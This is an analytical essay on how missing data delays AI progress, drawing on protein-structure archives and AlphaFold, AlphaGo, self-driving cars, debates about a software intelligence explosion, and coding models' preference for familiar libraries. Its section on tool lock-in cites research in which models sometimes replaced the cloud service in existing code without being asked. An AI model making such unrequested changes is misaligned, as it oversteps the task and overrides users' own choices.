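*The data universe of structural biology* (Berman, Vallat and Lawson, 2020) traces the Protein Data Bank (PDB) to informal meetings in the 1960s, when researchers shared structures by mailing punched cards or magnetic tapes. Some already thought a shared collection would help them predict new structures. In June 1971 the crystallographer Walter Hamilton offered to host one at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, and the PDB opened that October with seven structures.

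At first, contributing was voluntary, and the archive's head wrote letters asking crystallographers for their data. Some released their structures only on request, or never. In the 1980s almost 200 scientists signed a petition for compulsory sharing, and in 1989 the International Union of Crystallography published guidelines recommending that researchers deposit their structures. Journals gradually made deposition a condition of publication, and virtually all that publish such structures now require it. The PDB did not require the underlying X-ray measurements until 2008.

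The journals' rule cost little compared with the research it preserved. *Structural biology data archiving* estimates that storing a structure permanently costs about 1% as much as determining it. Without the rule, biologists would still have made most of the expensive measurements, and an AI developer could perhaps have asked each laboratory for them.

### What AlphaFold 2 learned from

Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, trained AlphaFold 2 on protein structures released by 30 April 2018. TBPN Digest's *AlphaFold creator John Jumper on turning a 50 year biology challenge* (2025) puts the number of structures at about 140,000. Each had typically taken months or years of laboratory work, while the main training run took about 11 days. In a 2020 blind test on structures that laboratories had solved but not yet released, AlphaFold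 2's median error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best system.

AlphaFold 2 also depended on databases of protein sequences, one of which covered 2.2 billion sequences. Biologists can read a protein's sequence far more cheaply than they can determine its shape. Sequences help predict shape because if two positions far apart in the sequence tend to change together as a family of related proteins evolves, they probably touch when the protein folds.

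Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy dropped substantially when a protein had fewer than about 30 related sequences, while having more than about 100 added little. They also measured accuracy without two large databases that include sequences from environmental samples such as soil. Removing one lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on a 100-point scale and removing the other lowered it by 0.7, but removing both lowered it by 6.1. Either database could replace most of what the other supplied, so removing only one at a time would have made both look nearly worthless.

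The researchers also used the network's own predictions as training data. A first version predicted shapes for 355,993 sequences, and they kept the predictions with the highest confidence. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from the PDB. This considerably improved accuracy. The gain doesn't violate the limit on what a model can learn from its predecessor, because the sequences were new evidence from nature. But the first version had to learn from measured structures before its predictions were useful.

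Later work supports this account. *OpenProteinSet* (2023) describes an outside replication of AlphaFold 2 from public data that averaged 73.8, compared with 74.6 for the original, although it relied on structures predicted by AlphaFold 2. *SimpleFold* (2025) reports reasonably good results from a much more general-purpose network trained first on the PDB alone and then on its own predictions, though training on predictions from AlphaFold 2 and a similar system worked better. Researchers now depend less on specialised network designs, but all these systems still start from measured structures.

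### How long a late start would have delayed AlphaFold

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of this delay, so this one is rough. It depends first on how many structures AlphaFold 2 needed, which was probably far fewer than it had. According to TBPN Digest, Jumper said that an outside group trained AlphaFold 2 on 1% of the data and still beat the original AlphaFold trained on all of it. That would be about 1,400 structures. This account is second-hand. The original AlphaFold was also much less accurate than AlphaFold 2, so 1,400 structures would probably not have been enough for the 2020 result.

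The rest of the estimate is based on the growth of the PDB archive. *The role of structural bioinformatics resources* reports that the PDB held over 80,000 structures after about 40 years, and that researchers added 9,250 in 2011, more than in its first 25 years combined. The table assumes that an archive started late would have grown on the same schedule until 2018 and then at the 2011 rate. It also assumes that AlphaFold 2 needed 80,000 structures, which is a cautious guess.

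| Year the archive opens | Structures in 2018 | Further wait for 80,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 (actual) | About 140,000 | None |
| 1977 | About 80,000 | None |
| 1993 | Under 9,250 | About 8 years |
| 2018 | None | About 9 years |

A six-year late start might therefore have caused no delay. The real archive had 80,000 structures by about 2012, but AlphaFold 2 came eight years later, partly because researchers had not yet invented the methods it used. Even a start 47 years late would mean a wait of only about nine years in this estimate, because the work goes much faster with modern equipment. If 20,000 structures had been enough, the wait would fall to about two years.

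But the 2011 rate is probably too fast for a new field. Crystallographers often work out a new structure from a similar one already in the PDB, so the work gets faster as the archive grows. Researchers also used the existing structures to design and test prediction methods for decades before AlphaFold. A field that started in 2018 would have had to do some of that work later.

More money could have shortened the wait. *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* estimated that determining nearly 90,000 structures again would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion, with high-throughput methods costing about $70,000 per structure. At that price, 80,000 structures would cost $5.6 billion and the full 140,000 would cost $9.8 billion, only slightly more than Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. Laboratories can work on different proteins at the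 same time, so three times as many laboratories could in principle reduce nine years to three. Large programmes to determine structures in bulk greatly sped up the PDB's growth around 2000.

*RCSB Protein Data Bank* gives a higher replacement cost, over $13 billion, and calls a total loss of the data "catastrophic and likely irreversible". The article argues for sustaining the archive, so it may overstate the danger. The largest AI companies could now afford to replace the data, but whoever paid would have to believe beforehand that the data would be enough. Biologists never needed that belief, because each structure was useful to them by itself.

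Researchers could also have measured the missing structures later, because a protein folds the same way in 2040 as it did in 1980. By contrast, a fault that a user reported in an old software version may be impossible to reproduce once that version and the computer it ran on are gone.

### Go with and without human games

DeepMind built Go programs both with and without human game records, which makthem the closest thing to an experiment on doing without such records. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the first approach. AlphaGo was trained to predict human moves using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on an online server. The network predicted the human move 57% of the time, and then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European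 champion, Fan Hui, 5–0.

Even this version ran short of human data. AlphaGo also needed to judge who was winning from any position, but the 160,000 human games provided only 160,000 results, however many positions they contained. A network trained on them memorised the results, with an error of 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on others. The researchers solved the problem by generating 30 million positions, each from a different game the program played against itself. Training on these positions made the two errors almost equal, at 0.226 on games the network had seen and 0.234 on others.

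AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started with a network that moved at random. Before each move, the program explored possible continuations in 1,600 simulations, which usually led it to better moves than the network would have chosen unaided. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

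l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖².

Here v is the network's forecast of the result and z is the actual result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. pₐ is the probability the network gives to move a, and πₐ is the probability after the search. The last term keeps the weights θ small. The network therefore learned to find immediately what had previously required a search, and the next search started from better estimates.

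After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0. A larger version trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. AlphaGo Master had learned from human games first and had beaten top professionals 60–0.

The 100–0 score exaggerates the benefit of dropping human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, the version trained for 40 days was rated 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee. When Silver and colleagues tested two of the network design changes separately, each added around 600 points.

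A fairer comparison is with a network of the same design trained only to imitate human players. That network was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. Lacking human games therefore caused a temporary delay of less than a day.

AlphaGo Zero could learn without human games because people had defined the rules of Go exactly. A computer can apply them, work out the position after any move and determine the winner without error. The researchers had to choose the scoring system with some care, since the rules people normally use give no clear result if a game stops early. Computers were also fast enough to play about 19 games a second. At an hour per game, two people playing continuously would have needed more than 500 years to play 4.9 million games.

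The same approach worked in other games with exact rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports superhuman play within 24 hours, again starting from random moves. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, hoped that similar techniques might work on protein folding. DeepMind succeeded at protein folding three years later, but it relied on the PDB. Jumper and colleagues explain that simulating the physics is intractable even for moderate-sized proteins, and that accurate physical models are hard to build. A program that guessed protein shapes would therefore have had no fast, reliable way to check its guesses.

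### Driving and the cost of practice

People have driven enormous distances, but until recently hardly anyone recorded what the driver saw and did. Developers of self-driving cars had to make those records themselves, and a system learning on public roads can't crash thousands of times to find out what works. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, use driving as a case study of this problem. According to Transformer's summary, self-driving developed in a similar way to self-play but took decades instead of hours, because safety and practical limits slowed every round of learning.

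Learning time depends on the number of rounds of data collection as well as the amount of data. AlphaGo Zero generated its games in batches of 25,000, so its three-day run contained about 196 batches, or one every 22 minutes. If a car developer needed as many rounds and each took a month of road testing, the process would take more than 16 years. The driving figures are invented to illustrate how much longer the same learning process can take when each round is slow.

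Rare events make road testing slower still. Prospect reports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that unusual situations explain much of the unexpected delay. Suppose a developer wants to show that its cars cause fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is roughly the rate for American drivers. If the true rate were exactly that, the chance of driving m million miles without a fatal crash would be

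e^(−m/100).

This falls to 5% at about 300 million miles. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would need six years to cover that distance, and 10,000 cars would need about seven months. In principle, a major software change restarts the count. Developers can learn sooner from minor collisions and near misses, which happen much more often, but these are an imperfect guide to fatal crashes.

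A larger fleet helps only if the cars are already safe enough to put on the road. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes a general cycle in which research leads to products, people adopt them, and their use gives researchers the feedback they need for the next improvement. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan concludes that "Adoption puts a speed limit on innovation", and says AI must now learn by doing because it has finished learning from the internet. He and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform most fields.

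Driving supports the first part of that argument better than it supports the forecast for most fields. Waymo's development goes back about 20 years, and modern neural networks were unavailable or immature for much of that time, so we can't tell from its history how much of the delay came from missing data and how much from missing methods. Go programs also made slow progress for decades before AlphaGo, despite having a perfect simulator. Mistakes are also unusually dangerous in driving. By contrast, a lawyer can correct an AI system's bad draft of a contract before anyone signs it, so developers of legal AI can collect feedback from a fairly unreliable product.

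Waymo now carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat, so the lack of recorded driving did not prevent the capability. Each trip can also add to the record. If a car meets a cyclist riding the wrong way, engineers can recreate the scene in simulation and vary the speeds and distances thousands of times. But the simulator has to predict how the cyclist will react, which physics doesn't determine. Sceptics quoted by Transformer describe a catch-22, in which models can't generate realistic data about messy environments until they have learned from such data. Fleets can get around this by collecting real examples, but only as fast as their cars encounter them on the road.

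Better learning methods could reduce the number of examples needed. Transformer notes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, with far less data than Waymo used. The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, since the teenager has already spent more than 15 years learning how objects move and how people behave. But it still shows that a learner with enough general knowledge can learn to drive with little practice.

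### Conditions that determine the delay

| | Go | Protein structures | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one observation | A fraction of a second of computing per move | About $70,000 per structure | Low for an ordinary mile, very high for a serious crash |
| Simulator | Exact | Too slow and inaccurate to replace measurement | Useful, but depends on real examples of how people behave |
| Does later data depend on earlier learning? | Yes, but a batch takes minutes | Mostly no | Yes, and testing each change takes much longer |
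| Calendar time | Three days to beat AlphaGo Lee | Perhaps 9 years for 80,000 structures at the 2011 rate | About 20 years of development at Waymo |

An ordinary observation costs far more for proteins than for board games or driving, yet money could probably have shortened the delay more easily for proteins than for driving. A laboratory can start on most proteins without knowing the shapes of others, so a rich buyer could have ordered thousands of structures at once. A car developer must learn how the current software fails before it can test the next version. More cars shorten each round of testing, but the rounds still have to happen one after another.

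This suggests a simple lower limit. If a skill takes r rounds of learning and each round lasts at least t, the calendar time can't be less than

T = r × t,

whatever the budget. For an archive of independent measurements, r is close to 1. In reinforcement learning on language models, r may be in the thousands, but t is short when a program can check the answers. The worst combination is a skill that needs many rounds and gives slow feedback, such as choosing research projects whose value becomes clear only after five years. Ten rounds of that would take 50 years, unless the learner could use records of past decisions or learn most of the skill elsewhere.

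Three cases are too few to establish this as a general rule, and they are not a random sample. Go and protein folding are famous because AI succeeded at them, while driving is famous partly because it took longer than its developers had promised. A missing archive may have prevented similar successes in other fields without anyone noticing, just as nobody would now be discussing AlphaFold's delay if biologists had never built the PDB. All three cases also involve specialised systems, which can't draw on other fields as language models do.

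Researchers can partly avoid this bias by looking for what a successful system still can't do. Some proteins switch between two different shapes, and AlphaFold 2 has predicted both shapes for some of them. In *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, Schafer and Porter (2025) used a version of the network trained on fewer measured structures to test whether it had learned general principles or memorized examples. They attribute some of its success to structures in the original training set. AlphaFold 2 may therefore still be unable to predict a shape of such a protein that nobody has measured, despite the 140,000 structures it had for other proteins.

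## Arguments about whether a delay would be permanent

This gap in AlphaFold 2's abilities need not last, because a laboratory could still measure such a shape next year. It is much harder to say whether missing knowledge could permanently hold back AI as a whole, because that depends on AI systems that don't exist yet. Tom Davidson makes the most detailed case for a limited delay in the essay on data bottlenecks that Forethought published in September 2026. He considers what he calls a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve rapidly without much more compute. He looks for data shortages that could stop this process from accelerating, and concludes that they would only slow it down.

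### Techniques without a literature

Davidson starts from the point where a company's AI systems alone would make about as much research progress as its human researchers alone. He expects those systems to be faster, more numerous and more knowledgeable than people, but to need far more data to learn anything new. They would match human researchers at today's methods largely because people have written millions of posts and billions of lines of code about those methods.

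The AI systems would then invent their own methods, perhaps including a replacement for the Transformer, and nobody would have written about these. Understanding a technique is harder than stumbling upon it. For example, Davidson notes that physicists understand general relativity far better now than Einstein did in 1917. So the AI systems might fall back below human level at using their own inventions, a setback Davidson calls the "paradigm tax".

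A company could make up for the lack of writing about a new technique by having its models write a large and varied set of examples, or by finding training methods that need fewer examples. It could also keep to familiar techniques, but would then lose whatever the new ones offered. In each case, progress would be slower than if the new techniques had already been written about. People also start with no experience of a new technique, and Davidson expects AI systems to eventually become much better than people at learning one, since they could practise across thousands of copies at once.

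The other main drawback Davidson describes concerns data quality. Developers have improved their data mostly by moving towards the best that human experts can easily supply, for instance by discarding bad web pages or paying bankers for demonstrations. Davidson calls that level the human-quality ceiling. Beyond that level, developers have no human examples to copy, so AI systems would have to make better ones themselves. One way is to let a model think about a problem for a very long time, then train its successor to reach the same answer quickly.

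He thinks AI can get past the ceiling, because experts can already set and check some tasks that they can't solve. He also points out that data in many fields has been approaching the ceiling for years, so if progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small. That is reasonable, although progress can look steady despite a delay, as it can in the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Davidson would be surprised if the two costs together made the software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

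### How much the handicap can grow

Davidson expects progress to keep accelerating because every new technique would have about equally little literature, so each step would be harder by about the same proportion. As an invented example, suppose the first step of AI progress takes 12 months and each later step takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. Even an endless series of steps would then take only 12/(1 − 0.7) = 40 months.

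| Handicap from missing data | First four steps, in months | Total for all steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 8.4, 5.9, 4.1 | 40 months |
| 1.5-fold on the first step only | 18, 8.4, 5.9, 4.1 | 46 months |
| 1.5-fold on every step | 18, 12.6, 8.8, 6.2 | 60 months |
| Starts at 1.5-fold and grows 10% per step | 18, 13.9, 10.7, 8.2 | 78 months |
| Starts at 1.5-fold and grows 40% per step | 18, 17.6, 17.3, 16.9 | 900 months |
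| Starts at 1.5-fold and grows 50% per step | 18, 18.9, 19.8, 20.8 | No finite total |

Davidson's essay contains both the second and the third case. In places he says that every new paradigm arrives without a literature. The handicap would then apply to every step, and the delay would grow towards 20 months. Elsewhere he says that the handicap disappears once AI systems can learn new techniques without a literature. If that happened after one step, the delay would stay fixed at six months for every later step.

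If the handicap grows by 50% per step, each step takes 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 times as long as the last, and progress slows down. Progress accelerates as long as the handicap grows by less than about 43% per step. But Davidson's estimate that the whole process would take at most twice as long fails at a much lower growth rate. In this example, the total passes 80 months if the handicap grows by more than about 11% per step. With 40% growth, progress still accelerates because each step is slightly shorter than the last, but the whole process takes 75 years.

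The handicap could plausibly grow. The first technique that AI systems invent may resemble the Transformer, so human writing would still help them understand it, but the fifth might build on four earlier techniques that they understood only partly. The handicap could also shrink as they got better at learning from few examples. Davidson describes a case where progress would be faster than forecasters expect. If improving data gets gradually harder as the data approaches the human ceiling, past trends already include that difficulty, which might end once AI systems were past the ceiling. He thinks a sudden increase in difficulty is more likely. Nobody has measured the handicap for any AI-invented technique.

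His argument also puts no limit on delays that occur before AI systems take over AI research. He thinks data shortages might significantly delay that takeover, because few records show good research judgement, and because skills learned through reinforcement learning still seem to generalise poorly. If automation came three years late, everything that depended on it would also come three years late. A reader commented under the essay that judging what to research next on a moving frontier may require learning from few examples. In that case, AI research might not accelerate until AI systems could already learn about as efficiently as people.

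### Tasks that nobody has recorded

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that better learning can't help much when there is no relevant data. He asks how far AI would have got with programming if the internet had never existed, and guesses that developers would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most tasks lack relevant data today, because the internet describes them but doesn't record anyone doing them. His example is the card game Dominion, which has plenty of published strategy advice. Claude writes about the game well but isn't very good at playing it.

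Reed doesn't expect AI systems to gain the missing knowledge by practising in a data centre, because they couldn't tell whether they were improving. He notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on the program-repair test SWE-bench. Some of the necessary information also doesn't exist until people act. A company can't know how customers will respond to a new product before offering it, and Reed doubts that any simulator could predict this.

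This is a good argument that AI systems will have to work in a field before they master it, but a weaker one that they need an archive first. A new employee may also have no record of how anyone did the job, and relies on general knowledge, a few explanations and correction from colleagues. Reed does not claim that the delay would be permanent. Transformer reports that he expects small difficulties to drag the process out for several years. It says the two sides disagree mainly about when AI will learn such work, with the slower estimates ranging from five years to 20 or more.

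Dwarkesh argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that developers need huge numbers of expert examples in every field where they want a model to be competent, because models need far more data than people do. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions, between 50,000 and about a million times as many.

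A common reply is that evolution had already trained the human brain. Dwarkesh answers that the human genome is only about three gigabytes, far too small to store the equivalent of a large model's weights. He also doubts that larger models would close the gap. In the Chinchilla scaling law, an infinitely large model could match the loss of an ordinary one with less text, D′, where

B/D′^β = A/N^α + B/D^β.

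Dwarkesh estimates the saving at about tenfold. With the corrected constants and a model the size of Chinchilla, it is about sevenfold, which strengthens his point. Larger models of the current kind would still need thousands of times more text than a person does.

However, the gap in a first education doesn't carry over equally to every later skill. Dwarkesh says that even a pre-trained model needs the equivalent of 100 professors to learn a new programming language, but the strongest agents in the tests on unfamiliar languages needed only a short reference card and an interpreter. His argument is more convincing for work that can't be checked automatically. Even there, he thinks inefficient learning can be worth the expense, because a company pays to train a model once and can use the skill in billions of sessions. A shortage of examples would then delay a skill until somebody paid for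 them, and the delay might last indefinitely for skills that few customers want.

### Learning methods that work in new fields

Davidson responds to the demand for examples in every field by arguing that a learning algorithm can transfer between fields even when a trained model can't. A network trained on chess is no use at Go, but the same learning algorithm, AlphaZero, mastered both games. Researchers developed the Transformer for text and then found that it also worked for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savannah, and people now use it to study string theory.

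He therefore expects that AI systems could develop an efficient learning method on digital tasks and then use it in the physical world. For example, they could develop the method on programming and mathematics, then test whether they could also use it to learn an online game, specialist accounting software and an old government computer system. A method that worked on all of these would probably work on other tasks too.

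Reed objects that AI systems could not choose between learning methods without a varied set of real problems. Davidson's test is a partial answer because digital tasks vary widely, but most give quick feedback and are easy to repeat. AlphaZero's method suited board games, with their exact rules, but not protein folding. If AI systems chose a method because it learned well from feedback every few seconds, it might learn poorly from feedback that comes once a year.

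People are the best evidence that much more efficient learning is possible, but they aren't evidence of how soon researchers will achieve it in machines. Reed thinks the record so far is weak, since better data seems to explain most past gains in efficiency. Davidson also says it is unclear how much less data language models need than they used to. His argument relies on several possible routes to efficient learning: better training from scratch, better in-context learning, synthetic data, or a completely new approach. If each had an independent 40% chance of success, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would succeed. But they might all fail for the same reason, so the real chance could be much lower.

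Efficient learning would make many delays shrink over time instead of grow. A skill without a literature would arrive once somebody wrote one or AI systems could learn the skill without it, whichever came first. If AI systems could do this from 2035, a skill otherwise due in 2030 would be at most five years late, one due in 2034 at most a year late, and one due in 2036 on time. The argument is weakest on the date, because if the paradigm tax also slows the research that leads to efficient learning, 2035 could become 2040 and each skill could arrive later.

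### Information that learning cannot recover

Even a perfect learner needs some evidence. willdepue, in *A Stargate for Data*, calls unwritten skills and undocumented processes the "dark matter of the internet", and says that no amount of data efficiency can replace information that doesn't exist. But some information that nobody wrote down still leaves traces. If E is all the surviving evidence and h is one possible answer, the best chance any learner has of being right is

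max over h of P(h | E).

A good enough learner can find an answer that nobody ever wrote down if the evidence fits only that answer. If the evidence fits four answers equally well, even a superintelligent system would be wrong three times out of four.

| Missing information | Example | How to recover it |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by other evidence | How to use a program that has no manual but whose code is public | Better reasoning and practice |
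| Still measurable | The shape of a stable protein | A new measurement |
| The result of a slow process | Whether a drug slows human ageing | Waiting, or finding old records |
| Lost | Why an engineer who has since died rejected a design in 1995 | Perhaps nothing |

The paradigm tax mostly concerns information of the first kind, because AI systems that invented a technique could run it, vary it and study the results. This is a good reason to expect the tax to be temporary.

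Slow processes can cause a fixed delay that money cannot remove. Transformer gives the example of an AI system that has to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. If researchers start the study eight years late, they get the result eight years late, however intelligent the AI system is by then. A sign in the blood might predict the outcome sooner, but researchers would first have to check that it was reliable. Old medical records could help with that if somebody kept them, so records that seem useless today may determine how soon a later AI system can learn something.

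The delay also depends on whether steps have a minimum duration. In the example with a 1.5-fold handicap, if every step of AI progress included an experiment that takes at least three months, steps would eventually take three months with or without the missing data. The delay would then stop growing at about 16 months. A missing artifact adds no further delay once another part of the work is slower.

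Lost information is the only strong reason to think a delay would be permanent, and it would rule out only a narrow set of capabilities. For example, nobody may ever find out why an engineer rejected a particular design, but an AI system could still learn to judge designs of that kind from other engineers' decisions, or by building and testing new ones. A capability would be permanently out of reach only if it depended on the lost facts themselves, as answering some questions about the past does, and people couldn't answer those questions either.

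Some losses can be prevented at little cost. willdepue suggests that AI companies ask important firms to stop deleting old records before anyone has agreed to buy the records. However, keeping records creates a privacy risk, and firms often have good legal reasons to delete them.

### Tools that never gain a literature

Developers might also avoid tools that have little written about them, which would keep more from being written. If a coding assistant works best with a popular tool, more people will use that tool, write about it and publish code that later models learn from. A newer tool might never have as much written about it, even if it is better.

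Models have favored familiar tools. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models coding tasks without naming a library (a package of ready-made code). The models used pandas, a data library from 2010, in 58% of the main set of tasks. They never used Polars, a 2020 alternative whose popularity on GitHub was growing twice as fast. For web servers, 88% of responses used Flask and 9% used the newer FastAPI. The researchers also set five projects where speed matters and Python is a poor choice. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 model-project pairs, and no model used Rust, a faster language.

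The models also rarely used the languages they recommended. The language they ranked first for a project was the one they used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations, so they evidently had information about alternatives. But these were old models such as GPT-3.5, and the researchers chose newer libraries that the models had underused. One of the better models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, already used FastAPI more often than Flask.

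Developers can also lose time when AI assistants are unfamiliar with their tools. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 3,011 programming problems in nine languages. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, solved 79.8% in Python but only 24.3% in Erlang and 20.8% in Racket. Whole applications that AI assistants built with popular sets of tools typically needed one or two rounds of correction, while those built with niche sets often needed five to ten. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated AI's effect from the advantages popular tools already had.

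Their results also show that a newer language can catch up. DeepSeek-V3 solved 71.2% of the problems in Rust and 67.8% in C, which is decades older. But Rust built up much of its literature before chatbots existed, an advantage that newer languages may not have.

Evidence from coding agents at work is mixed. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 changes that agents had proposed to real projects and found 3,988 different outside libraries in them. That is far more variety than models show when they start a project from scratch. But only 1.3% of the changes added a library the project did not already list, so much of the variety probably came from people's earlier choices.

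*Precedent or Intent?* (2026) found the same tendency in smaller choices, such as how to name a field or format a response. Four agents made the same default choices when a project had no existing style, and followed the existing code when it consistently did the opposite, each in 359 of 360 runs. Agents would apparently keep using an unusual tool if somebody had already chosen it, but they would also keep using an old tool in the much larger number of projects that already have one.

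*Who is using AI to code?* (2025) reports that generative AI leads some programmers to try libraries they have not used before, and combinations of libraries that nobody has used before. This is the best evidence against lock-in, although a library that is new to one programmer may already have thousands of forum answers. AI companies' commercial interests, as well as documentation, could affect which tools models favour. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) cites research in which models favoured particular cloud companies and sometimes replaced the service used in existing code without being asked.

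Whether lock-in lasts depends on how strongly popularity affects each new choice. Let o be the odds that a developer picks the new tool over the old one, and let a be the new tool's advantage in quality. In a simple model, the odds in the next period are

o_next = a · oᵏ,

where k is the strength of the pull towards popular tools. If k is 1 or less, a better tool eventually overtakes the old one. If k is above 1, the new tool declines unless its odds start above a^(−1/(k−1)). With a = 2 and k = 1.5, it needs a 20% share of users to survive, although it is twice as good. With k = 1.2, it needs only 3%.

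Nobody has measured k, but toolmakers can probably lower it with guidance files like Modular's. They can also pay for examples or have an AI system write and test them. Lock-in is more likely when nobody owns the new method, such as an unfamiliar laboratory technique, because nobody then has much reason to pay for such work.

AI research could become locked in too, if companies respond to the paradigm tax by avoiding techniques that their models handle badly. A technique might need a year of expensive examples before it outperformed the Transformer, and a company under pressure to release its next model might not wait. One company that paid for the examples could end this lock-in, because its competitors would have a reason to follow.
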